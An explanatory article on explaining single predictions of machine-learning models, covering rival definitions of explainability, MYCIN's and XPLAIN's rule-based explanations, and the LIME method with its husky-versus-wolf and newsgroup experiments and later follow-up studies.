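# Explainability in computer science: explaining a single prediction

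## What it means to explain one prediction

Computer scientists call a system explainable when a person can get an understandable account of why it produced a particular output. Interest in explainability goes back to the expert systems of the 1970s and grew quickly in the 2010s, as programs that learn from data began to influence who gets a job, parole or credit. Researchers usually call the field explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI.

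An imaginary bank uses a model to decide on loans. A model here is a mathematical function that turns an input into an output. The input is a loan application, described by features, which are single items of information such as monthly income, years in the current job and missed payments. A prediction is the model's output for one input, in this case one application. It can be a class such as "refuse", a score or an answer, and it need not concern the future.

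The bank could write its model by hand. A simple scorecard might start every applicant at 50 points, add 10 for each €1,000 of monthly income and 2 for each year in the current job, subtract 15 for each missed payment, and approve at 60 or more. An applicant who earns €3,000, has held the same job for two years and has missed two payments gets 50 + 30 + 4 − 30 = 54. The bank refuses the application, and anyone can see why by following the addition.

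Now suppose the bank trains a neural network instead. *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back* (Räz, 2024) describes the general procedure. The bank collects past cases as pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), where xᵢ holds a borrower's features and yᵢ records whether that borrower repaid. An optimisation procedure adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, until the function F it computes gives values F(xᵢ) close to yᵢ. The bank holds back some cases to check that F also works on borrowers who weren't used in training.

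Each unit of the network multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds them up, passes the sum through a simple fixed function and sends the result to the next layer. Training only reduces the error, so no weight has to correspond to a rule that a loan officer would recognise. The effect of two missed payments may run through thousands of weights and depend on every other feature. The bank therefore has no list of reasons to give, even though it has every weight. A draft international specification on explainability from the standards bodies ISO/IEC (2025) likewise notes that a structure of millions of parameters does not usually count as intelligible.

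A black box is a model whose workings are hidden or too complex for a person to follow. The bank's network is both to the applicant, who cannot see its weights and could not interpret them anyway. The bank's engineers can see the weights, but the network is still too complex for them to follow. Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, argue that opaqueness is a matter of degree and depends on who is looking and what they already know.

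### The definition and its parts

The refused applicant asks why. Räz points out that this question is very open, since in principle it concerns the entire history that led to the prediction. The applicant may actually want to know why the application was refused rather than approved, or which similar applications would have been approved.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), the paper that introduced the explanation method LIME, defines explaining a prediction as "presenting textual or visual artifacts that provide qualitative understanding of the relationship" between the components of one input, such as the words in a text, and the model's prediction.

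An explanation of a single prediction accounts for one output for one input, such as a model's refusal of a particular loan application. It does not address whether the applicant would in fact have repaid or whether the bank's lending policy is wise. One person can show the explanation to another, and it can use different terms from the model's. For instance, a network may process a text as long strings of numbers, while the explanation highlights words. In the paper's example, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and the doctor sees a short list of symptoms in which sneezing and headache support the prediction and the absence of fatigue is evidence against it.

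The definition doesn't say who should understand the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues address this a little later, when they observe that machine learning practitioners may be able to read a small Bayesian network (a diagram of how probabilities depend on one another), while laypeople may be more comfortable with a few weighted features. The definition requires only "qualitative understanding", so the applicant should learn which facts affected the score and whether each raised or lowered it, but need not be able to recompute the score. The definition also doesn't require the explanation to be true; the paper adds that as a separate criterion.

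One form of explanation is a feature attribution, which gives each feature a number for its contribution to the prediction, measured against a baseline (a reference input or set of inputs). On the scorecard, the baseline could be an applicant with €4,000 a month, five years in the job and no missed payments, who scores 100. The refused applicant scores 54, and the 46-point difference divides exactly into −10 for income, −6 for time in the job and −30 for missed payments. If the baseline applicant had €2,000 a month instead, the refused applicant's income would contribute +10. Both figures are correct, so an attribution means little without its baseline. In a network, the features' effects rarely separate this cleanly, and any division of the score needs further assumptions.

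When the input is an image, researchers often draw the attribution as a heat map, with colour over the pixels. A counterfactual explanation states what change to the input would have changed the output. For example, with one fewer missed payment, the applicant would have scored 69 and got the loan. For language models, another candidate explanation is the chain of thought, the reasoning text the model writes before its answer.

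### Local or global, post hoc or interpretable, faithful or plausible

A local explanation covers one prediction or its close surroundings, while a global explanation covers the model's behaviour as a whole. Income may matter most across all the bank's applicants yet have played no part in this refusal. So, as Ribeiro and colleagues warn, an explanation that is accurate near one input may be wrong about the model in general. A faithful global explanation would also cover the single case, but few models have one that a person can understand. Mittelstadt writes in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* that a person can understand a whole model only when it is relatively simple, with few features and few interactions between them.

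A post hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure applied to a trained model. An interpretable model is simple enough that a person can follow how it computes its output. The scorecard is interpretable, whereas the network needs a second program to produce the reasons in the refusal letter. That program often fits a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the complex one either everywhere or, as in LIME, near one input. Many researchers call the surrogate itself an explanation. Mittelstadt reasonably finds this confusing and treats the surrogate as a tool that people can use to derive explanatory statements about the original model.

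Models also become harder to interpret as they grow. Most people can follow a shallow decision tree, a branching series of questions about the input. Sokol and Flach observe that many readers can't follow a large tree without an algorithm to extract the relevant part. Small trees can also mislead. Sokol and Flach cite a study in which people without technical training took the question at the top of the tree for the most important one.

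Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model does, and plausibility is how convincing it seems to a person. "Two missed payments" would convince most refused applicants, even if the network had based the refusal on their postcode. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021) make a similar distinction in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They ask that an explanation be "meaningful", so that its intended readers understand it, and that it have "explanation accuracy", so that it correctly reflects how the system reached its output. Meaningful is not quite the same as plausible, since a person can understand an explanation and disbelieve it. They also separate explanation accuracy from decision accuracy, since an explanation can accurately describe how the model reached a mistaken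 refusal. They expect the two requirements for explanations to conflict, because a detailed explanation can be accurate but useless to a layperson, while a short one is easy to follow but leaves things out.

### Rival definitions

Several later definitions include what Ribeiro and colleagues left out of theirs, most commonly that explainability is relative. *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* (2019) gives the core idea that a system is explainable only with respect to certain aspects and for certain groups. Chazette, Brunotte and Speith developed this idea in *Exploring Explainability* (2021), after a review of 229 papers and a workshop with philosophers and psychologists. They define a system S as explainable with respect to an aspect X, relative to an addressee A and in a context C, if and only if some entity E can give A information that enables A to understand X in C.

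In the 2021 definition by Chazette and colleagues, the aspect being explained might be the relation between inputs and outputs, the parameters, or the system's purpose, so explaining one refusal is just one case among many. The explainer E need not be the system. The bank's network could be explainable to an auditor with a week and a laptop but not to an applicant on the telephone. Chazette and colleagues define a capacity of a system, whereas Ribeiro and colleagues define an act, so a bank could satisfy the 2021 definition without ever sending anyone a reason.

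Sokol and Flach move the weight from the artefact to the person's thinking. They condense their view into an equation:

Explainability = Reasoning (Transparency | Background Knowledge)

The bar means "given". Transparency stands for the insights someone has extracted about the model, such as the attribution of −30 points to missed payments. These insights become an explanation only when someone reasons about them in light of what the recipient already knows, which produces understanding. The same printed list might therefore explain the refusal to one applicant but not to another who takes −30 for a sum of money. This means nobody can establish that a refusal letter explains anything by inspecting the letter alone. Sokol and Flach suggest questioning the recipients to test their understanding. A bank might ask applicants whether a higher income would have led to approval.

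*In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) defines an explanation as a piece of information that contributes to understanding. It need not complete that understanding, because people usually explain things over several exchanges. The person who understands is a representative member of a target group, in a given context and with a given goal. This suits a bank, which writes one kind of letter for applicants in general. The paper also allows the explaining system and the explained system to differ in place and time. In its example, a man fails to get coffee from a smart machine and later learns from an app on his phone that the machine was still being cleaned.

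Later in the same paper, Leue and colleagues make the definition much stricter, requiring the information to be "provably correct" and its contribution to understanding to be measurable. They support the change partly with two imagined traffic scenarios, in one of which an ambulance driver needs a reliable route through a junction. Proof may be realistic for a system that engineers built from explicit models, but it mostly isn't for the bank's network. A surrogate that fits approximately near one application would not meet the definition, however useful it was. They concede in their conclusion that these added properties "are not necessary for explanations". Building correctness into the definition also makes "false explanation" a contradiction in terms, although false explanations are much of what this field has to study.

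Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025), in *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, also make accuracy a condition, but for a different term, *explainable*. They define an explanation of a model as a representation of it in a language, for an audience and for a purpose. The model is *explainable* if some representation is accurate to the model, is in a language the audience understands, and meets the purpose. It is *explained* only once somebody has produced and verified such a representation. Their criterion for inherent explainability covers whole models and requires a checked claim about what each part does and about each way the parts combine.

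On these grounds they deny that feature attributions are explanations at all. An applicant can learn from an attribution that income and missed payments mattered, but not whether their effects add, multiply or interact. The attribution is at most evidence for a claim about how the model behaves. This argument seems right about understanding the network, but it is less persuasive about a single refusal, where "your missed payments lowered this score more than anything else did" is already a claim that an engineer can check.

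The standards bodies ask for less in some respects. Phillips and colleagues count any evidence, support or reasoning related to a system's output or process as an explanation, even if it is unintelligible or wrong. Their other principles address quality. They also require the system to recognise cases outside its competence, such as a picture of an apple shown to a bird classifier, which the per-prediction definition does not require. The published specification, ISO/IEC (2025), defines explainability as a property that enables a given human audience to "comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour". Behaviour is broader than one prediction, and in the draft it includes statistical properties of all the system's decisions.

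The ISO/IEC draft allows two kinds of "reasons". A rationale identifies causes that affected the decision. A justification is sufficient for choosing the decision but assumes nothing about what actually affected it. For example, a letter citing the bank's rule on missed payments could justify the refusal even if the network had never used that rule. An explanation under the ISO/IEC wording therefore does not have to be faithful.

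### Explainability and interpretability

None of these definitions has become standard. *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (2026), a literature review, covers 105 studies, only 56 of which define explainability, even implicitly. Sokol and Flach list seventeen words that authors use more or less interchangeably. They also collected circular definitions, such as one that calls something explainable when we can interpret it.

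The two most common terms, "explainability" and "interpretability", cause the most confusion because sources define them differently. ISO/IEC acknowledged a "terminological inconsistency" in the field and chose "explainability" as the umbrella term, whereas Räz classes the methods of explainable AI under interpretability. NIST (2021) argued that the two are distinct requirements. In *AI RMF 1.0*, NIST's framework for managing the risks of AI, explainability covers how a system made a decision and interpretability covers why. ITI (2022), a technology trade association, uses "explainability" for the why. Readers therefore have to check the meaning in each document, and NIST's definitions may change again because it is updating its framework.

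From here on, "explainability" is the general term for the property of a system that lets a person get an understandable account of why it gave a particular output. "Interpretable" applies only to models that a person can follow directly, like the scorecard. An explanation of a prediction is an account, meant for a person, of why a model gave this output for this input. It is still an explanation if it is unfaithful to the model or if nobody finds it convincing.

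## How MYCIN explained its medical advice

MYCIN was an expert system, a program that applies rules supplied by specialists. Researchers at Stanford University built it in the 1970s to advise doctors on serious infections, first of the blood and later meningitis. It used a doctor's answers to questions about the patient to work out which organisms were probably responsible and to recommend drugs. *Rule-Based Expert Systems* (Buchanan and Shortliffe, 1984) collects the project's main papers.

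MYCIN's explanations began as a debugging aid. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a chapter in that book, Edward Shortliffe added a command that displayed the rule behind the question MYCIN was asking, in LISP, the language the system was written in. The team then saw that the same rule in English would partly justify the question to a doctor. Randall Davis later turned the command into WHY and added another, HOW.

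### Rules, goals and certainty factors

Each MYCIN rule has a premise and a conclusion. In plain words, Rule 009 reads: if the organism is gram-negative (the result of a standard dye test) and round, then there is strong evidence (0.8) that it belongs to the genus *Neisseria*.

The 0.8 is a certainty factor, which *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) defines as the strength of belief in the conclusion if the premise were definitely true. Several rules can support the same conclusion, and MYCIN combines two supporting factors a and b as a + b(1 − a), so each new piece of evidence closes part of the remaining gap to 1. In one of the paper's examples, the doctor has already suggested *E. coli* with certainty 0.3. A rule that contributes about 0.24 raises this to 0.3 + 0.24 × 0.7 ≈ 0.47, and two more rules raise it to 0.55 and then 0.74.

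These numbers look more precise than they are. William Clancey, a member of the team, noted that they mix probability with a judgement of how harmful it would be to overlook a diagnosis. MYCIN's decisions on meningitis cases hardly changed when he and a colleague varied the numbers over a wide range, according to *The Problem of Evaluation*, another chapter in the book.

MYCIN reasons by backward chaining, starting from a goal and looking for rules that could achieve it. To identify an organism, it collects the rules whose conclusions concern identity and checks their premises. If a premise depends on something unknown, such as the organism's general category, MYCIN makes finding that out a new goal and applies further rules or asks the doctor. It therefore asks every question in order to check a rule, and it can display that rule on request.

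### WHY and HOW

Scott and colleagues print part of a consultation in which MYCIN's fifteenth question is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The doctor types WHY. MYCIN replies that the answer will help determine the organism's category, and it displays Rule 037, separating the conditions it has established from the one it still has to check. The established conditions are that the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative (able to grow with or without oxygen). If the patient also caught the infection outside hospital, there is strong evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes *E. coli*.

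When the doctor types WHY again, MYCIN moves up one goal. It needs the category to identify the organism, and it displays Rule 003, which would use the category for that purpose. Repeating the command would eventually lead to the main goal of the consultation.

HOW goes the other way, from a conclusion back to its support. When the doctor asks how MYCIN established that the organism is facultative, it cites Rule 027, which gave 0.8 for facultative and 0.2 for anaerobic (growing only without oxygen). When the doctor asks how it established that the organism is gram-negative, MYCIN answers "You said so" and gives the number of the question the doctor had answered.

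MYCIN can answer this way because it keeps a history tree. Each node holds a goal and the ways the program tried to achieve it, including which rules succeeded, which failed and why. After the consultation, the doctor can ask about this record in ordinary English. In one example, the doctor asks why MYCIN ruled out streptococcus. Only Rule 033 could have identified the organism as streptococcus, and it required a round organism, but this one was a rod. The loan applicant who asks why the bank refused the loan wants the same kind of answer.

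### Why the trace is faithful

MYCIN explains its advice by translating the rules it runs into English. The rules are combinations of about 60 basic functions, each with an English template, and the translator fills in the template's blanks from the rule. If a specialist changes a rule, both the advice and the explanation change. In *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, Swartout (1981) contrasts this method with "canned" text, which a programmer writes separately and may forget to update when the code changes.

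The trace is therefore faithful by construction, without a surrogate model or an estimate of what mattered. Modern rule lists share this advantage when they are short enough to read. A neural network has no ready-made rules to print, so researchers who want to trace its computation must first find meaningful parts in it.

MYCIN's explanation routines did not read the code of the rule interpreter, the part of the program that decided which rule to try next. Programmers wrote their own knowledge of the interpreter into these routines, so a later change to the interpreter could have made some explanations wrong.

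The trace also leaves out why the rules have the form and order they do. Clancey (1983), in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, points out that MYCIN tries the rules for a goal in numerical order, which is the order in which people entered them. This is often why MYCIN asks one question before another. Some conditions also have a purpose that the printed rule doesn't show. For example, one rule requires the patient to be over 17 and an alcoholic. The age condition is there mainly to keep MYCIN from asking whether a child is an alcoholic, though in the printed rule it looks like medical evidence.

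### What the tetracycline rule leaves out

Clancey noticed these gaps when he tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students through a tutoring program named GUIDON. His best-known example, a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to a patient under eight, had puzzled him for years. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), he recalls that in April 1975, three months after he joined the project, he wrote an essay about why the rule was so hard to understand.

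If a doctor asks why MYCIN has not recommended tetracycline for a six-year-old, the program can cite the rule and the child's age. It cannot give the medical reason, which is that the drug binds to growing bones and teeth and permanently discolours the teeth. MYCIN does not represent these steps, but it can give the right advice without them because they are the same for every child.

A doctor may still need to know the reasons behind a rule. Suppose that a child has a life-threatening infection and the only suitable drug is one that the rule forbids because it discolors children's teeth. A doctor who didn't know about the discoloration couldn't weigh it against the risk of death, and so would have no basis for making an exception. Wallis and Shortliffe give a similar example, a rule for prescribing two antibiotics together that does not mention that they reinforce each other against a particular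 bacterium.

This criticism does not apply equally to all of MYCIN's rules. Some rest on definitions or everyday facts, such as the rule that a male patient is not pregnant, and Clancey accepts that stating the fact is enough to explain them. Rules based on causes need more explanation, and it is unclear where that explanation should stop. Explaining how tetracycline binds to bone, for example, soon leads into chemistry. Clancey suggests that people are usually satisfied once an explanation reaches something they already understand, such as why nobody wants blackened teeth.

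He also wrote a small program that applied this idea to MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis. It restated each rule as part of the usual course of an infection, from when an organism enters the body to when symptoms appear. For a rule linking alcoholism to one type of meningitis, it explained that alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth reach the lungs and weakens the patient's defences.

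### How XPLAIN kept the reasons

Meanwhile, William Swartout faced the same problem at MIT with the Digitalis Therapy Advisor. Digitalis strengthens and steadies the heartbeat, but a useful dose is close to a poisonous one. The program lowered the dose for patients with conditions that made them more sensitive to the drug.

The program produced its early explanations by translating its code into English. For a patient with high blood calcium, it reported that it had set a "factor of reduction" to 0.75 and added the condition to a list of reasons. Both statements were accurate, but neither explained why calcium mattered, and the second described only the program's bookkeeping. In informal trials in 1979, one user asked why the program recommended temporarily reducing the dose. Swartout himself had to explain that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis.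 He compares such a program to a cook who follows a cake recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for.

*XPLAIN* (Swartout, 1983) describes a system that writes the advisory program and records how it did so. The system starts with two kinds of knowledge. Its domain model contains medical facts, for example that low potassium, high calcium and digitalis can each make other parts of the heart more likely to take over from its natural pacemaker. This may lead to ventricular fibrillation, a dangerous disturbance of the heart's rhythm. The system's domain principles are general methods. One is roughly to give less of a drug if the patient has a condition that can cause the same danger as too much of that drug.

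An automatic programmer, which Swartout calls the Writer, breaks the goal of administering digitalis into smaller goals. When it reaches the goal of anticipating poisoning, it applies this principle to the medical facts. Low potassium and high calcium both match, so the Writer produces an instruction to reduce the dose for each. To handle patients with both conditions, it checks that neither condition causes the other and that their effects add up, then puts the reductions in sequence. Each reduction multiplies the dose by a number below one (0.8 turns a dose of 0.25 into 0.20), so the dose can never become negative. XPLAIN stores these steps and the facts that matched.

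When the finished advisor asks for the patient's potassium level and the doctor types "why?", the advisor uses this record to answer. It replies that it is anticipating digitalis poisoning, that low potassium and digitalis can both lead to ventricular fibrillation through the same mechanism, and that it therefore reduces the dose if potassium is low. If the doctor then asks about calcium, the advisor gives a shorter answer that points out the similarity to potassium. Its explanations for doctors leave out the bookkeeping steps, but a programmer can choose to see them.

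Swartout used XPLAIN to rebuild major parts of the advisor but did not finish the program. XPLAIN could not explain the checks that the Writer made before combining two reductions, although Swartout acknowledged that whether their effects add together is a medical question. Its answers also included only facts in the domain model, so a doctor could learn that low potassium affects the heart's pacemaking, but not how.

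### Two different questions

In their criticisms, Clancey and Swartout distinguished what a system did from why doing so is right. A trace shows only what the system did. If MYCIN had contained a medically baseless rule, such as one against prescribing tetracycline to patients born on a Tuesday, its explanation would have reported its reasoning just as accurately.

The old Digitalis Advisor, for example, reduced the dose for patients with myxedema, a thyroid disease, because its programmers had classed the disease as a cause of increased sensitivity to digitalis. Its trace reported the reduction accurately. When Swartout tried to fit myxedema into XPLAIN's model, it failed the check that each condition's effects add to those of the others. He returned to the medical literature and found that myxedema slows the removal of digitalis by the kidneys, so the program should have handled it in a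 different calculation. Having to justify the adjustment led him to an error that an accurate trace would have repeated.

A justification can also be false when the rule is sound. Clancey notes that medical students learned to associate low glucose in the spinal fluid with bacterial meningitis by imagining bacteria eating the glucose. Research has discredited this account, but it still helps students remember a useful rule. In the terms used for explanations of predictions, the account is plausible but not correct.

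XPLAIN's justifications are more closely connected to the program than justifications in the ISO/IEC draft's sense, which may have played no part in a decision. The Writer used XPLAIN's medical facts to produce the advisor's code. The justifications still depend on those facts being right. By 1993 Clancey had become more cautious about justifications in general. He wrote that the team had once thought of them as objective records of why a rule was correct, but he would now call them "post-hoc design rationales", which help people understand why someone wrote a rule and how to improve it.

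### Did the explanations help?

The MYCIN team formally evaluated the program three times, each time testing its medical advice rather than its explanations. In the first two evaluations, specialists approved of about 75% of the advice. The third used ten meningitis cases and mixed MYCIN's recommendations with those of nine people, ranging from specialists to a medical student. Eight outside experts judged the recommendations without knowing which came from the program. MYCIN did about as well as the specialists, whose approval ratings were at best 70–80%.

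None of these studies measured whether WHY and HOW helped a doctor understand the advice or notice a mistake. *The Problem of Evaluation* lists the ability to explain decisions among the things that deserve formal testing, but says researchers had assessed essentially no expert systems for acceptability to users. The team reviewed some of MYCIN's inadequate answers in seminars in 1979 and 1980. They found, as Clancey had, that some answers lacked medical reasons. They also found that the program had sometimes misinterpreted what the user wanted to know.

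*An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes* (Teach and Shortliffe, 1981) gives better evidence that doctors wanted explanations. It reports a survey in which 146 physicians rated 15 possible requirements for a computer consultant from −2 to +2. The ability to explain its decisions rated highest, with an average of 1.42, while never making an incorrect diagnosis averaged −0.45. More than half of the physicians had signed up for a course on medical computing, so they may have been unusually interested in the subject. The survey asked about consultation systems in general and did not test MYCIN's explanations.

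Swartout considered XPLAIN's explanations better than the older advisor's, and the printed examples support his view of the medical reasons given. However, he reports no formal test of whether doctors understood the new explanations better or made better decisions with them.

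## The husky classified as a wolf

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether explanations helped people notice a faulty model, which the MYCIN team and Swartout had not done. For the 2016 paper that introduced LIME, they deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. They hand-picked 20 training images so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the sum into a probability. Its features came from an early layer of Inception, an image network that Google had already trained. On 60 further images, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal looked like.

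The subjects were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten images with the classifier's predictions but no explanations. Eight predictions were correct, but the classifier mistook a wolf without snow for a husky and a husky in snow for a wolf. The researchers asked the students whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. The students then saw the same images with explanations, which showed the parts of each image that counted most towards the prediction, and answered the same questions.

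The number of students who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3 after they saw the explanations. Three evaluators read the students' reasoning and decided by majority whether each student had named snow or the background as a possible feature. Before the explanations, 12 students had done so, though all of them had also suggested other patterns, and afterwards 25 had.

### How LIME finds the snow

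LIME stands for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". Model-agnostic means that it works with any model, because it needs only the model's outputs. For an image, it proceeds in five steps:

1. A segmentation algorithm divides the image into patches of similar neighbouring pixels, known as superpixels.
2. LIME makes many copies of the image and greys out a random subset of the patches in each.
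3. It runs the classifier on every copy and records the probability of "wolf".
4. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
5. It fits a linear surrogate to these results, using only a few patches. The surrogate's coefficients are the explanation.

For text, LIME removes words instead of greying out patches. In both cases it looks for the surrogate that solves

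ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

Here x is the original image and ξ(x) is its explanation. The function f gives the classifier's probability for one class, such as "wolf". G is the family of permitted surrogates, and g is one of them. "Argmin" means the g that makes the expression in brackets smallest. L measures how badly g approximates f near x, πₓ measures closeness to x, and Ω(g) penalizes the complexity of g.

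For linear surrogates, L is a weighted sum of squared errors over all the copies:

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))², with πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

The classifier receives the altered image z, while the surrogate g receives only z′, a list of ones and zeros that records which patches are visible. D is a distance between the altered copy and the original, and the kernel width σ sets how quickly a copy's weight shrinks with distance. The penalty Ω(g) is zero if g uses at most K patches and infinite if it uses more. Finding the best K patches would take too long, so LIME selects K patches with the lasso, a form of regression that pushes small coefficients to zero, and then refits their coefficients. Explaining one Inception prediction took about ten minutes in 2016.

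### An example with two patches

Suppose that an image has only two patches, the snow and the dog, and that the classifier gives these probabilities of "wolf":

| Visible patches | Probability of "wolf" |
|---|---|
| Snow and dog | 0.90 |
| Snow only | 0.85 |
| Dog only | 0.15 |
| Neither | 0.10 |

A surrogate can reproduce all four numbers by starting at 0.10, adding 0.75 if the snow is visible and adding 0.05 if the dog is visible. LIME would therefore report weights of 0.75 for the snow and 0.05 for the dog. The surrogate that Ribeiro and colleagues give has no constant term, but this example needs one, the 0.10. *S-LIME* (Zhou, Hooker and Wang, 2021) includes a constant in its version of the regression.

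Because the fit is perfect, how much each copy counts doesn't matter. Suppose instead that a classifier gives 0.90 when both patches are visible and 0.10 in the other three cases. No linear surrogate can match all four. If the copies count equally, the best fit starts at −0.10 and gives each patch a weight of 0.40, so it predicts 0.70 for the original image instead of the classifier's 0.90. As σ shrinks and the copies nearest the original count for far more than the rest, both weights approach 0.80. Both figures are reasonable measures of a patch's effect. Hiding one patch from the full image lowers the output by 0.80, while 0.40 is the average drop when the other patch may be hidden too. A reader who sees only the weights can't tell which effect they measure.

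Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a linear surrogate may fail when a model is highly non-linear even near the input. They also point out that patches can't express every reason for a prediction. For example, no single patch is responsible when a model labels sepia photographs "retro".

"Why Should I Trust You?" tested LIME's faithfulness in a case where the right answer was known. The test used logistic regressions and decision trees trained to classify book and DVD reviews, with each model restricted to at most ten words for any one review. LIME's ten-word explanations recovered on average more than 90% of the words the model had used. This is good evidence that LIME is faithful to simple text models, but nobody has a comparable list of true reasons for a large image network.

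### Two classifiers for newsgroup posts

The paper's other experiments with people used a flaw that nobody had planted. The task was to sort posts from old internet discussion groups into "Christianity" and "Atheism". One classifier was 94.0% accurate on posts held back from training. LIME's explanations showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those examples were in the atheism class.

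The researchers trained a second classifier after removing many such words by hand. It scored 88.6% on the held-back posts, lower than the first, so anyone choosing by that test would have picked the first. But on 1,638 web pages about the two subjects, the second classifier was more accurate, at 69.0% compared with 57.3%.

The researchers asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, which classifier would do better in the real world. The workers knew the basics of religion but were not experts in machine learning. Each saw six documents, with up to six words highlighted for each classifier. The experiment had four versions, each with 100 workers. The highlighted words came either from LIME or from a simpler procedure that removes the most influential words until the prediction changes, and the documents were either random or specially selected. Workers did well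 in all four versions, and best with LIME and specially selected documents.

Other workers improved the worse classifier by marking words that it should ignore. Three rounds took each chain of workers just under 11 minutes, and those shown selected documents had removed about 200 words on average by the end. The retrained classifiers did much better on the web pages, which the workers had never seen.

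The selection method, submodular pick, is designed to show a person as much of the model's behaviour as possible in a few explanations. It first explains every document and puts the results in a table W, in which Wᵢⱼ is the size of word j's coefficient in the explanation of document i. The importance of a word is Iⱼ = √(Σᵢ Wᵢⱼ), so words that matter in many documents score highly. The coverage of a set of documents is the total importance of the words that appear in at least one of their explanations. The method repeatedly adds the document that raises coverage most.

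Suppose one explanation contains "Posting" and "Host", another "Posting" and "Re", and a third "Bible" and "church", all with coefficients of 1. "Posting" has importance √2 ≈ 1.41 and the other words 1. The method starts with either of the first two documents, since the words in each have a total importance of 2.41. The other would then add only 1, because "Posting" is already covered. The method therefore picks the third, which adds 2. This greedy procedure always reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage. The guarantee applies to words in the explanations, so its value depends on how good the explanations are. A person may also still fail to see what the selected cases have in common.

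Ribeiro and colleagues had no version of their method for choosing which predictions to explain that worked on images, because a patch in one photograph has no obvious counterpart in another. In the husky experiment they chose the ten images themselves, including the two mistakes that revealed the classifier's reliance on snow.

### Would the students have noticed anyway?

The husky experiment had no control group that looked at the ten images a second time without explanations. Some students may have changed their answers because they had longer to think, or because being asked the same question twice suggested that their first answer was wrong. *Two4Two* (2021), a paper on a synthetic dataset for such experiments, lists the study among several that lacked a baseline. The experiment also had no sound classifier for comparison, so the fall in trust doesn't show that explanations help people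 tell good models from bad ones.

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, added the control that the original husky experiment lacked. They repeated the task with 242 people and a similar biased classifier, and assigned each person to a single condition. They asked people to predict the classifier's answers on new images, without explanations in view, rather than asking about trust. After three training sessions, people who had seen no explanations were right 62.9% of the time. People who had seen a sham heat map, made without reference to the classifier, did no better, at 61.4%. Three of the six real heat-map methods improved accuracy significantly, and people who had seen the best of them, Grad-CAM, were right 84.1% of the time.

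This makes it more likely that the students in 2016 learned something from the explanations themselves. However, Colin and colleagues did not test LIME, and the benefit depended on the task. When people had to predict how a network would label photographs of two similar fox species, none of the methods helped. The researchers suggest that a heat map shows where to look but not what matters there. Snow is easy to recognise once someone points to it, whereas a highlighted ear could matter for its shape, colour or texture.

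The students in the husky experiment were also unusually likely to guess the flaw, because it was large, visible and familiar from their courses. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked 200 people to rate dog-breed classifiers from 1 (definitely would not recommend) to 5 (definitely would). About half of the participants had trained a machine learning model. Some classifiers relied on a planted signal, and the researchers warned only some participants about such signals.

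Without a warning, participants gave the flawed classifiers a median rating of 4 if they saw only predictions and 3 if they saw any of three kinds of explanation. The explanations may have made participants more cautious, but did not lead them to reject the classifiers. With a warning, only one method lowered the median to 2, and it measures the influence of a concept the user has to name in advance. Adebayo and colleagues also found that heat maps often highlighted a planted tag on an X-ray even when the model didn't use it. They did not test LIME either.

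*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic, suggesting that some methods may reveal unknown flaws. Like part of the work by Adebayo and colleagues, it compares explanations of flawed models with those of sound ones. But an engineer checking a single model usually has no sound copy to compare it with.

There is less evidence about whether LIME helps people in other tasks. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (Galinkin, 2022) describes an experiment in which people edited hotel reviews to make a language model less confident while keeping the meaning clear to a human reader. LIME's explanations did not help them, but the coefficients of a single linear model trained to imitate the language model across all inputs did, perhaps because those coefficients, unlike a local explanation, could still apply after people had changed the review.

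### Patches, kernel width and chance

LIME's user must choose how to divide the input, how wide to make the kernel and how many copies to generate. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) studied how to divide the input, using a network that sorts scanned documents into types such as invoices and forms. Many documents in the dataset carry identification codes that give away their type. Earlier researchers had found that networks often rely on these codes, a real shortcut of the same kind as the snow.

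Telnoff and colleagues compared ordinary superpixels with boxes drawn around pieces of text. LIME with text boxes ranked the code as the most important region in 15 of 60 sampled documents. With SLIC, a common superpixel algorithm, the code was among the top five regions in only 5 of those 15. In the other 10, its average rank was about 39, so a person looking at the main regions would have missed it. The superpixels had merged the small code with the background. The researchers could choose better regions partly because they knew what documents look like and which shortcut to expect.

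They also repeated LIME with the same settings and new random copies, then measured how well the rankings of the patches agreed. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the average was 0.432 for Quickshift, another superpixel algorithm, 0.792 for SLIC and 0.933 for text boxes. A plain grid of 16 squares was the most stable, at 0.975, because LIME needs fewer copies to estimate fewer coefficients. But the grid was less faithful than text boxes, meaning it was worse at finding the regions that changed the network's output.

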